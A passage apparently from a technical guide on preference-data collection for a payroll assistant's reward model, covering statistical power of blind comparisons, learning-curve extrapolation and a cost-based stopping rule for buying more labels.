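With 300 comparisons, 56% is about two standard errors above an even split. At three labels per comparison and $5 a label, the last two tests cost $9,000. The check on wrong amounts can detect only large increases. If 10% of the existing policy's responses contain a wrong amount, the new policy's rate would have to reach about 15% before the team could be confident of an increase.

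### When to stop collecting

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training data. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) describes extending such a curve to find when further labelling is no longer worth the cost. The payroll team trains the same reward model on 1,125, 2,250 and 4,500 pairs, with each smaller set contained in the next. Suppose its accuracy on the held-out pairs is 67%, 69.5% and 72%. Each doubling adds 2.5 points, so another doubling, to 9,000 pairs, should bring accuracy to 74.5%.

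A small error in the measured accuracy changes that estimate a lot. If the measured 72% is wrong by one standard error, or 1.4 points, the number of pairs needed for 74.5% could be from about 6,100 to 13,300. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, found the same problem in image recognition. Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, took 900,000 images. Curves fitted to the first 600,000 predicted accuracy with errors of one to six points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

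Lucas and colleagues also found that some formulas for the curve were almost always too optimistic and others too pessimistic. They suggest fitting several to get a range, collecting data in up to five rounds, and fitting the curves again after each. Their experiments covered only computer vision, but the advice suits preference data, which teams already collect in rounds to keep up with the policy.

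A learning curve can look flat too early if the horizontal axis shows the number of pairs instead of doublings. In *ResponseRank* (2025), an ordinary reward model's score rose from 33.2 with 10% of the data to 46.2 with 50% and 52.6 with all of it. It gained only one point between 80% and 100%, but that step is only about a third of a doubling. At the average rate of nearly six points per doubling, the expected gain was about 1.9 points, and the results are too noisy to rule out a gain of that size.

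Curves can also jump, as Wang and colleagues found in *WorldPM* when the training loss of their largest model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million preference pairs. A payroll team will never reach that scale, but the jump shows why extending a curve far beyond the data is risky.

The payroll team can set a stopping rule by writing down, before each round, the smallest improvement worth paying for. Doubling the training set would cost about $37,000 at the earlier average of just over $8 a pair, so the team might require a gain of at least two points in held-out accuracy. It would stop collecting pairs if even the most optimistic curve predicts less than that, or if the last two rounds failed to improve the policy in blind comparisons. The forecast gain of 2.5 points justifies starting another round, but not ordering all 4,500 pairs at once.

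The team should draw a separate curve for each type of request, since accuracy on corrections may still be improving after accuracy on deadlines has levelled off. The held-out set contains only about 167 corrections, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so the team would first have to label more test pairs of that type.

A flat curve doesn't always mean that the team has enough data. The reward model may be close to the highest score that errors in the held-out labels allow, it may be too small, or it may need a second pass through the same pairs. In one comparison by Malik and colleagues, eight of the 18 best reward models had a second pass. Testing these explanations costs less than buying another round of labels. If none of them holds, the team should compare 500 fresh pairs from the updated assistant with 500 more pairs of the old kind, and buy more of whichever kind improves the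 policy more.
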